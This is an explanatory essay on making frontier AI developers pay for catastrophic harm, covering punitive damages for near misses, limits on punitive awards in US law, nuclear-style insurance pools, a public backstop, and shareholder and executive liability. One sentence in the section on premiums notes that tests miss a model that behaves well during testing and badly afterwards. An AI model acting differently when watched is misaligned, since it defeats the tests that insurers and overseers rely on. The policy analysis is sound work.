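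The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed "foom liability", which would leave juries less freedom. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself. As Weil and Filan describe the proposal, a court would check the accident against a list of warning signs, and each sign present would increase the punitive damages by a fixed formula. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and many of them are matters of degree. But he thinks a legislature could usefully enact a better formula if experts found one whose terms juries could easily estimate.

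Engineers may learn little about what to fix, even from an accurate award. A jury might find that the developer ran a $2 billion risk but not explain how much of it came from poor supervision and how much from the model's training.

### American limits on punitive awards

American courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so they would not award them against a developer that was merely careless, or one that was strictly liable despite being careful. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this requirement has no economic justification, because a court needs to increase the damages if a defendant has escaped paying for earlier harm, whether or not the defendant's behaviour was shocking.

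Judges have not followed this advice, or Polinsky and Shavell's. Weil suggests this may be because many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, which seems out of place when a company has done nothing outrageous. State courts and legislatures could drop the requirement. But Weil admits that courts are unlikely to do so, and that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always make suing harder.

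The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, each of the 100 patients would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. At nine times, the punitive damages would total $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

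The Supreme Court has allowed some exceptions. It said in *Campbell* that a higher multiple might be acceptable if an especially outrageous act did little economic harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded. The Court's reasoning resembles Weil's about near misses, but TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential harm was to the company that sued.

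This difference matters because the Supreme Court ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. Most of the harm in N would fall on people outside the lawsuit. Weil could reply that his proposed award is meant to deter a risk rather than to punish an injury, but no court has accepted that distinction for a risk to the whole public.

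*Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, set an even lower limit. The court reduced a $2.5 billion punitive award to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation, because it thought large punitive awards had become too unpredictable. It based this ruling on federal maritime law rather than the Constitution, so the limit does not automatically apply to AI developers. At that ratio, Weil's patients would receive only $10 million in punitive damages in total.

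A new statute could help, since part of the constitutional concern is that defendants should know in advance what penalties they face. The objection about harm to strangers would be harder for a statute to overcome. Weil also suggests paying some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would avoid giving each patient $20 million for a $100,000 injury, but the developer would pay just as much, so a court might still consider the total excessive.

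### Should lawsuits be the main way to govern AI?

Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation at the centre. They think tort law is useful while there is little regulation and would remain a helpful addition afterwards, but they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

One of their reasons is that developers may be judgment-proof, which is the problem Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve. They also point out that tort law develops slowly, because a case may take years and most end in settlements that set no precedent. Weil agrees and therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules before any accident.

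Van der Merwe and colleagues also describe a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developers most eager to release a powerful model may be the ones who most underestimate its danger. The threat of damages will not restrain a company that is sure it will never have to pay them. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the risk.

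Weil's best argument against relying on regulation is that a government can require only precautions someone has already thought of, while a company that expects to pay for all the risk it creates has a reason to look for new precautions. He also expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

This argument depends on a developer being able to estimate the damages a court will later impose, and on near misses being common enough that the developer actually pays them. Neither condition is certain to hold. Regulation doesn't depend on either, so a government that doubts them has good reason to require basic precautions as well. Weil does not oppose such rules, provided they don't replace liability. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to rely more on liability or on regulation.

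Both sides accept that tort law can't deal with some harms, such as AI-generated propaganda that influences an election. Weil also concedes that tort law can't make a leading company pay for harm caused by the race it sets off. Suppose Meta publishes a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers learn from it and nearly catch up with OpenAI, which responds by hurrying out a model that injures people. Meta helped cause those injuries, but no court would plausibly make it pay for them. Weil thinks trying would be wrong as well as impractical, because the connection between Meta's release and the injuries is too remote. He suggests that governments might regulate the release of such models directly, let competitors coordinate despite antitrust law, and negotiate with other countries.

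Even if every part of Weil's scheme worked, a developer would only behave as if it could pay for all the harm it might cause. In the example of two competing firms, that was not enough, because a firm that took the precaution alone would lose too much business to its rival.

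## Can insurance make developers bear the risk?

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has its own money at stake, so it may insist on precautions that the developer would rather skip. Victims can also collect more, because the insurer pays even if the developer goes bankrupt. But insurance gives the developer less reason to be careful. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than this moral hazard increases it. Researchers agree that this sometimes happens but disagree about how often.

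### How an insurer can reduce risk

An insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect their work and refuse to cover those who ignore its advice. It can also make customers pay part of each loss, or reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's safety terms.

Some insurers have gone further and paid for safety work themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer may do this when its customers won't. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street gains from that added protection while the owner does not.

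The same reasoning applies to research on AI safety. Suppose an insurer has sold a $20 billion policy to each of five developers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a catastrophe. A research project that cost $0.3 billion a year and halved that chance for all five would save the insurer $0.5 billion a year on average. The insurer would therefore gain by funding it, although no single developer would.

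A $20 billion policy does much less to make the invented firm take its $1 billion precaution. The precaution lowers the insurer's expected payout by only $0.1 billion a year, and an accurate premium would fall by the same amount. Added to the $0.1 billion that the precaution already saves the firm, this brings the total saving to $0.2 billion a year. The firm's assets and insurance together would have to exceed $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

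Refusing cover is a stronger threat than raising the premium, at least where the law forbids a company to operate without insurance. But an insurer has little reason to insist on a $1 billion precaution that saves it $0.1 billion, and it could lose the customer to another insurer that doesn't insist. Insurance on this scale can get developers to take cheap precautions, such as isolating test systems better, but not expensive ones.

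Competition between insurers can also push premiums below the level needed to cover the risk. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, an insurer that charges far too little has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. By then it may have won most of the market from insurers that charged enough.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

The longest experiment with catastrophe insurance for a dangerous technology is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Electricity companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. Congress required the companies to buy that much, promised another $500 million of public money, and freed them from liability above the total. It expected the arrangement to last ten years, by which time insurers would know the risks better. Congress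 has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024.

The operator of a nuclear plant must buy the largest private policy available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. The policy comes from a pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, because no single insurer wants the whole risk. After a large release of radioactive material, companies cannot argue in their defense that the accident was not their fault.

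If the harm exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, including those not involved in the accident. This is called a retrospective premium because it falls due only after the loss. An owner owes at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. With about 95 reactors, the total could reach almost $16 billion. The law limits annual payments to about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years, although the fund can borrow to pay victims sooner.

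The operator's policy and the shared payment together come to about $16.3 billion, and the companies owe nothing above that cap.

| Harm from one accident | The operator's own policy | All reactor owners | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion, or about $5 million per reactor | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $483.7 billion |

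If damages from an accident exceed the cap, the President must send Congress a plan for compensating the public in full. Congress has promised to take whatever action is necessary, which could mean charging reactor owners more or using taxes. The law does not specify which, so victims can't be sure who would pay them.

No American accident has yet required the shared payment. By 2000, the insurance pool had paid about $151 million in claims and legal costs, nearly half of it for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

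The shared payment gives each owner a small financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. If each reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance a year of a very large accident, the owner of a single reactor would expect to pay about $156,000 a year for accidents elsewhere. The payment is the same for every reactor, so an owner with an excellent safety record gets no discount.

### What is the cap worth to the industry?

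A cap on liability is a subsidy, because companies would otherwise have to insure against larger accidents or risk bankruptcy. Economists estimate the subsidy's value by multiplying the chance of an accident above the cap by the losses left uncovered. They have little evidence about such rare accidents, so they may infer the chance from the premiums that private insurers charge to cover smaller accidents.

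Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, the economists Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as $2.3 million, or $237 million for the whole industry. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it was only $600,000 per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

A simple calculation explains much of the range. An accident that cost $150 billion, as Fukushima did by one official estimate, would exceed today's cap by about $134 billion. The table shows how the expected yearly loss depends on the chance of such an accident.

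| Chance per reactor per year | Expected loss above the cap, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $13.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.13 million |

Engineers' studies of American reactors suggest that the worst accidents are very unlikely, but the studies may leave out failures nobody has thought of. Anyone setting a premium for an AI catastrophe would face the same problem with even less evidence.

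People living near planned reactors challenged the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. A lower court agreed that the cap encouraged irresponsibility and did not ensure that victims would be paid. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978. It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage private nuclear power, and that a $560 million fund backed by a promise of further action was a fair substitute for suing a company that might run out of money.

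The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, because plants still had to pass the same safety review to get a licence and the company would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. But the judges were deciding whether the law was rational enough to be constitutional, which is an easier test to meet than whether it gave companies the right incentive. A frontier AI developer in the United States needs no licence comparable to a nuclear operator's, so the court's first reason would not apply to a similar cap for AI.

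### Did mutual insurance make nuclear plants safer?

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plant owners set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover damage to their own plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. The mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations when it sets premiums, so owners of poorly run plants pay more.

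American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since then, and they now run about 90% of the time, up from less than 60% around 1980. The mutual's contribution is hard to isolate because the federal regulator tightened its rules after the same accident, the institute began its inspections, and later changes to electricity markets rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. All the plants also joined at about the same time, so there is no similar group of uninsured plants for comparison.

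The nuclear mutual may also have had an easier job than an AI mutual would. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, more than ten times what insurers paid for harm to the public. Most precautions against a meltdown protect the owner's property as well as the neighbours, so owners wanted many of them anyway. An AI model that helps criminals attack a hospital leaves the developer's data centres undamaged. An AI mutual would therefore have to cover harm to outsiders, because one that covered only developers' own property would have little reason to prevent such an attack.

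### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurance for AI accidents is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Businesses may be able to claim under these policies, but their insurers have not charged for the risk. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

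Insurers have started to exclude AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injuries and property damage. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

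Few of the exclusions that insurers have filed have reached policies so far, according to Bloomberg Law. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports that the insurer AIG described its own requests as a precaution and had "no plans to implement them". But an insurer that has permission to use an exclusion can add it when a customer's policy comes up for renewal, and is most likely to do so just after a serious accident.

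Businesses can also buy specialist AI policies, whose limits have generally been in the tens of millions of dollars. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which would rule out most advanced AI. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Several of these contributors work for insurers or AI companies and would benefit from such a market.

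Developers have little insurance. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is less than a thousandth of the harm in the invented firm's accident. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

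Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. As quoted by the National Law Review, the prospectus warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It added that the company might be unable to get cover for some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

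International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 94 pages. A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later claim the company misled them, so the warning isn't a prediction. But it shows that Anthropic has considered a catastrophe that insurers could not pay for, and the company would therefore struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one.

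Anthropic can pay for a much larger accident than it could in 2025, when Trout thought a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt it. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, and a private sale to six technology companies raised $26 billion. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had most of the money it had ever raised.

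But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If it went bankrupt, suppliers could claim for their broken contracts, and they would generally be in the same group of creditors as accident victims. Suppose it had $200 billion left and owed victims $500 billion. With no other claims, victims would receive 40 cents on the dollar. If suppliers were owed another $300 billion, victims would receive 25 cents. Insurance money set aside for victims would avoid this because suppliers could not claim it.

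### Five proposals for larger cover

Trout wants a "narrow mandate" in which the government makes a few leading developers insure against catastrophes and leaves routine accidents to the ordinary market. This would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that could afford to hire AI experts and inspect each developer closely. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because a developer could then meet the requirement by insuring itself, with nobody else's money at stake. OpenAI's reported idea of setting aside investors' money for lawsuits has the same weakness.

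Weil would also require insurance, but the minimum cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon might need far more cover than one whose model could only write poor malware. This gives developers a reason to remove dangerous capabilities that few customers need. It also discourages them from looking for such capabilities, so someone else would have to run or check the tests.

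Trout estimated that insurers can supply up to roughly $20 billion of cover. If Weil's rule requires more than insurers can supply, it becomes a ban on releasing the model. A government might want that result for the most dangerous models, but it should decide on a ban openly, because the amount of cover available also depends on unrelated losses, such as those from last year's hurricanes.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes charging a bankrupt developer's rivals for whatever damages it could not pay. Reactor owners all owe a similar payment after one owner's accident. The developer that caused the harm would still lose everything first, so its own incentive would not change. The proposal would instead give the developer's rivals a strong reason to watch it.

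Suppose the invented firm has four much richer rivals that would split the unpaid $480 billion equally. With a 1% annual chance of an accident, each rival would expect to pay $1.2 billion a year. The $1 billion precaution would save each of them $0.6 billion, so they could each pay the firm $250 million to take it and still be better off. Rivals that also supply the firm may not need to pay, because they can make safety a condition of the contract. Google and Amazon, for example, already supply Anthropic with computing power.

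Shared liability would be less effective against a developer that did not depend on its rivals, or one based abroad. Rivals might also be unable to pay after an AI catastrophe, when investors would probably be selling shares in every AI company. Making innocent companies pay may also seem unfair. Reactor owners accept a similar arrangement, but they can owe at most about $166 million per reactor, not $120 billion.

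Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds for the largest AI risks. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive interest that includes payment for the risk. If a defined disaster happens before the bond matures, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. If no such disaster happens, they get their money back. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer that may itself have failed.

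Insurers mostly use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and the world market was worth only around $60 billion in 2025. Investors like them partly because a hurricane doesn't usually make the stock market fall. An AI catastrophe might, so investors would want a higher interest rate. They would also need a clear definition of the disaster, which is easier to write for wind speed than for harm caused by AI. And unlike an insurer, thousands of bondholders are unlikely to inspect a developer's laboratory.

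In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the state act as insurer of last resort. Developers would have to pay the government a yearly fee based on how dangerous their work was, and the government would cover harm too large for developers and private insurers to pay for.

The table compares who would pay if the invented firm, with $20 billion of assets, caused accidents of three sizes. For illustration, it assumes that Trout's mutual covers $20 billion, that the firm manages to buy the $50 billion of insurance Weil's rule requires, and that the bond is worth $10 billion and pays only for harm above $10 billion.

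| Proposal | $1 billion of harm | $20 billion of harm | $500 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate | The firm or its ordinary insurer | The mutual, and so the other developers | Mutual $20 billion, firm $20 billion, $460 billion unpaid |
| Weil's growing cover | The insurer | The insurer | Insurer $50 billion, firm $20 billion, $430 billion unpaid |
| Friedman's shared liability | The firm | The firm, which is ruined | Firm $20 billion, four rivals $120 billion each |
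| Catastrophe bond | The firm | Bondholders $10 billion, firm $10 billion | Bondholders $10 billion, firm $20 billion, $470 billion unpaid |
| State as last insurer | The firm | The firm, which is ruined | Firm $20 billion, state $480 billion |

Only Friedman's proposal and the public insurer could pay for all of the $500 billion accident. The others would still be worth having for accidents costing a few billion or tens of billions of dollars, which are probably much more likely. For the largest risks, Weil would supplement insurance with punitive damages after near misses, which insurers would have to pay and would include in the premium.

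### What cyber insurance teaches

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, argues that cyber insurance mostly failed to make companies protect their computers better, despite many people's hopes, and that AI insurance is likely to disappoint for similar reasons. Insurers often relied on questionnaires and had little reliable evidence about which security measures worked. After a breach, the victim's lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep the findings out of court, which also prevented insurers from learning from those findings.

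Early cyber insurance policies were badly priced and led to heavy losses, and insurers responded by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better data, according to Semafor. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many also began to refuse customers that lacked basic protections, such as two-step login. This improvement is partly encouraging for AI, but cyber insurers learned from thousands of ordinary break-ins, and insurers could not learn about a $500 billion catastrophe in the same way.

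Trout and colleagues accept that past claims are a poor guide to AI risk, because the technology changes faster than insurers can collect data. They suggest basing premiums on tests of what a system does, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break into a customer's network. Testing should work reasonably well for common failures, such as a customer-service agent that promises refunds it should not. It works less well for a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards.

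AI accidents may also affect many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. An insurer can cover thousands of house fires because they rarely happen together. A mutual with five developers as members would also have difficulty covering simultaneous claims, because it has few members to share each loss and one disaster could damage all their businesses.

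Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz doubt more generally that insurers make good regulators. Their 2022 paper, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, is one of the main sources for the sceptical side of Trout's survey. The sceptics describe insurers that undercharged to win customers and failed to cooperate on safety. Some encouraged customers to hide information or carry out safety checks just for show, because this reduced legal claims, though it didn't reduce harm. An insurer also has little reason to pay for safety improvements at a company that may switch to a competitor next year.

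The specialist mutual Trout proposes would address the last point, because its members could not easily leave and it would benefit from any research it funded. It would also not need to undercharge to win customers. The proposal's narrow scope helps its case too. Trout finds that insurance is most useful for rare accidents that hurt outsiders, whereas the sceptics' evidence comes from many kinds of insurance, including some where the potential benefit was small.

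A mutual has a different weakness because the developers would own their inspector. If the invented firm and its identical rival formed one with $20 billion of cover for each, the $1 billion precaution would save each member only $0.2 billion a year. Each would be $0.8 billion better off without the precaution, so they would vote against requiring it. A government could reduce this problem by demanding more cover or setting minimum safety rules that the mutual had to enforce.

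Trout also considers the worry that mandatory insurance might become an excuse not to regulate AI. A country seems able to have both, since American nuclear reactors have private insurance and a government regulator that can close them. The insurer can respond to each plant's record, and the regulator can require precautions that the insurer has too little reason to demand.

### A free backstop and a priced one

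A government can promise to pay for catastrophes without charging companies for the coverage, as the Price-Anderson Act does for harm above its liability cap. This helps victims but creates moral hazard, as an expected rescue does. If the government instead charges a fee that falls as a company becomes safer, the company has a reason to take care long before an accident.

Suppose the government covers the $480 billion that the invented firm cannot pay. It could charge the firm nothing, the same fee whatever the firm does, or the expected cost. The last column includes the $0.1 billion a year that the precaution saves the firm by protecting its own assets.

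| Backstop | Yearly fee without the precaution | Yearly fee with the precaution | What the precaution saves the firm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | $0.1 billion |
| Flat fee | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Fee based on risk | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

The firm takes the $1 billion precaution only if the fee depends on risk. The precaution, the fee and its own expected loss then cost it $3.5 billion a year, the same amount its activity costs society. If the technology earns only $2 billion a year, the firm shuts it down. A flat fee would also make it shut down, but a firm that stayed open would pay the same fee whether or not it was careful.

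Governments already back terrorism insurance in different ways. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the lack of cover stopped building projects and grounded aircraft. The US government responded with a programme that charges insurers nothing in advance, although it can recover some of its spending afterwards through a charge on policies. Britain's terrorism insurer, Pool Re, pays the Treasury for a guarantee. Neither arrangement fits AI closely, because a developer can do much more to make its model safe than the owner of an office tower can do to prevent terrorism.

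A public insurer would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and an inaccurate estimate would make its fee wrong. If it estimated a tenth of the assumed risk, the hypothetical firm would pay $0.48 billion a year, too little to justify spending $1 billion to halve its risk. If it estimated ten times the assumed risk, the firm would pay $48 billion, more than twice what it owns. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, and score their answers with a method designed to encourage honesty. The method rewards people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which makes it harder to gain by repeating the popular view. But employees who want their company to pay less could agree on their answers in advance.

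Politicians may also keep the fee too low. For decades, the US government's flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. AI developers are richer and better organised than homeowners, and a government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals has another reason to undercharge them.

The fee would raise $4.8 billion a year, so the government would need a century to collect $480 billion. If a disaster came sooner, taxpayers would have to lend the rest. But the fee can deter a developer even if nobody ever makes a claim, because the developer pays it every year before any disaster. This makes it one of the few financial incentives that could still work against the risk of human extinction, where nobody would be left to claim. The government could also spend the money on research to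 reduce the risk.

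## Should shareholders and executives pay when the company cannot?

Shareholders and executives, like insurers and governments, could cover what a bankrupt developer owes. The shareholders collected the profits and the executives made the decisions, yet the law usually spares both groups from paying the company's unpaid damages. Some legal scholars want to make shareholders liable for those damages, and others want to make executives liable.

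### Charging shareholders in proportion

In their 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman propose that when a company can't pay all its tort damages, its shareholders should pay the rest in proportion to the shares they hold. Lenders would still have no claim on shareholders.

Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two partners with no other money own the rest. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. Under the rule for ordinary partnerships, victims could collect all $200 million from the wealthy investor. Under the proportional rule, she would owe 5% of it, or $10 million, and the other $190 million would probably go unpaid.

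The proportional rule collects less money than the partnership rule, but it keeps shares easy to trade. Under the partnership rule, the risk of owning a share depends on how rich the other owners are, so every shareholder would have to keep track of the others' wealth. The proportional rule removes that dependence and lets investors limit their risk by holding shares in many companies. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that large stakes in dangerous companies would become less attractive, which might leave fewer big investors watching the managers.

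The law would also have to specify which shareholders are liable. If only the owners on the day of the judgment had to pay, they would sell their shares beforehand or give them to someone who could not pay. If the owners on the day of the harm had to pay, courts could not apply the rule to diseases like those caused by asbestos, which develop over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman would choose the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company closes without a successor. Anyone who held shares on that date would remain liable after selling them. Later buyers would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could continue.

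If shareholders had to pay the $480 billion that the hypothetical firm could not pay, the $1 billion precaution would save the firm and its shareholders $2.5 billion a year, as much as it saves society. The precaution would still pay for itself if courts could collect only 38% of the $480 billion.

Most shareholders have no say in a company's precautions. Hansmann and Kraakman expect them to influence managers through the share price, which would fall if a company took large uninsured risks. They add that if shareholders had no influence, making the company itself pay damages would have little point, since shareholders bear that loss too.

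### Could courts collect the money?

Hansmann and Kraakman guess that damages would rarely exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. An investor with $5,000 in the company might then owe $25,000, which would hurt but not ruin someone with a $100,000 portfolio. The invented firm's shortfall is 24 times its assets. The same investor would owe $120,000 if the firm's shares were worth only as much as its assets, but about $1,700 if they were worth $1.4 trillion. The proposal works much better for a company with a high market value.

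Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki objects that the proposal would require thousands of lawsuits. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) suggest that Congress could send all claims from one catastrophe to a single court and charge the costs of collection to shareholders who refuse to pay.

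They were replying to the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who raised a harder problem. He expected shares in dangerous companies to end up with people American courts can't make pay, such as foreigners. Other investors could use derivatives, contracts whose value follows the share price, to earn similar returns without owning the shares.

Hansmann and Kraakman answer that derivatives are harmless as long as whoever holds the actual shares can pay. They would require that American courts be able to reach at least 60% of the shareholders in risky industries, unless the company bought a lot of insurance. They admit the figure is arbitrary, but it would be enough for the invented firm, because the precaution would save about $1.5 billion a year for the firm and the shareholders within the courts' reach.

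A company could also raise nearly all its money from bonds and leave the shares to a few risk-takers with little else to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts treat such bonds as shares. They doubt that many people are rich enough to buy a chemical plant, competent to run it and willing to risk bankruptcy. But they quote a 1990 news report about a Texas oil trader who offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to move to Switzerland to keep his assets out of reach of American courts.

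### What happened when shareholders were liable

California made shareholders liable for their companies' debts in proportion to their holdings from 1849 until 1931, and its industry grew anyway. In England, almost 1,000 companies had shareholders with unlimited liability by 1844, and some had thousands of shareholders. People will evidently buy shares without limited liability. These examples don't show that liability prevents accidents, because accidents large enough to bankrupt a listed company were rare at the time.

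Federal law and most American states imposed double liability on bank shareholders until the 1930s. If a bank failed, someone who held shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose them and owe up to another $1,000. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, courts had little difficulty stopping shareholders from evading this rule. But doubling what shareholders can lose would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the invented firm's shareholders stood to lose $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the precaution would save them only $0.2 billion a year.

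The evidence that double liability made banks safer is mixed. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Does More "Skin in the Game" Mitigate Bank Risk-Taking?*, compared banks before the Great Depression, when owners' liability differed by state and regulator. They found no evidence that double liability had reduced risk-taking. One possible reason is that depositors who expected shareholders to pay watched their banks less closely.

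### The New England bankers

Better evidence comes from a change in marriage law. In the nineteenth century, a wife's property generally passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New state laws let women who married later keep their property separate. A banker who married after his state's law therefore had less to lose if his bank failed than a colleague who married before it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks run by these two groups in New England between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later were probably younger, which might also explain their bolder lending, but age explains less well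 why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

Liability might also have discouraged useful risks. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked whether about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, which required a large investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the date of the bankers' marriages made no difference.

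The study supports personal liability for the people in charge, but it looked at bank failures, which were common enough for a banker to worry about and involved sums a family could pay. An AI catastrophe would be too rare to worry an executive in the same way, and the damages would be more than a family could pay.

### The suit against TEPCO's former executives

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, TEPCO shareholders sued the company's former executives on its behalf because its audit board had not done so, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. Ten years later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.32 trillion, then about $97 billion, to TEPCO rather than to the people who had lost their homes, as Fortune (2022) reported.

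The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami, despite a 2002 government assessment (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not consider the forecasts "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). In the only criminal case over the accident, a court acquitted three former executives in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*).

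Even if the award had been upheld, its size would have added almost no deterrence. An executive, like the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example, would lose everything he owned long before damages reached $97 billion.

### When personal liability changes a decision

A smaller sum can still influence an executive, because she doesn't pay for the precaution herself. Suppose the invented firm's chief executive owns $50 million and would lose all of it in an accident. Halving the 1% chance of an accident is worth $250,000 a year to her. She would therefore approve the firm's spending $1 billion on the precaution if it reduced her bonus by $100,000, but not if it reduced her bonus by $1 million.

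By the same reasoning, she might approve precautions that cost far more than they are worth. Hansmann and Kraakman think executives who were fully liable and uninsured would overspend on safety or, more likely, resign. Their replacements might be people with few assets who accept the risk for a high salary. Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, argues that scholars have been too quick to dismiss making top officers liable for their companies' torts, and that lawmakers should seriously consider it.

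Executives also rarely pay out of their own pockets. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, often lets a company reimburse executives who acted in good faith, and lets it buy liability insurance for them. If the company or its insurer would pay the chief executive's $50 million, the precaution protects only her job and reputation, not her money. She may have to use her own money if a catastrophe bankrupts the company and exhausts the policy, but she still can't lose more than she owns.

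Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence. Under American food and drug law, a responsible officer can be guilty of a crime without having taken part in it or known about it. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. Park was fined only $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak. Such laws apply to executives who could have prevented the harm, which is harsh when the failure happened several levels below them.

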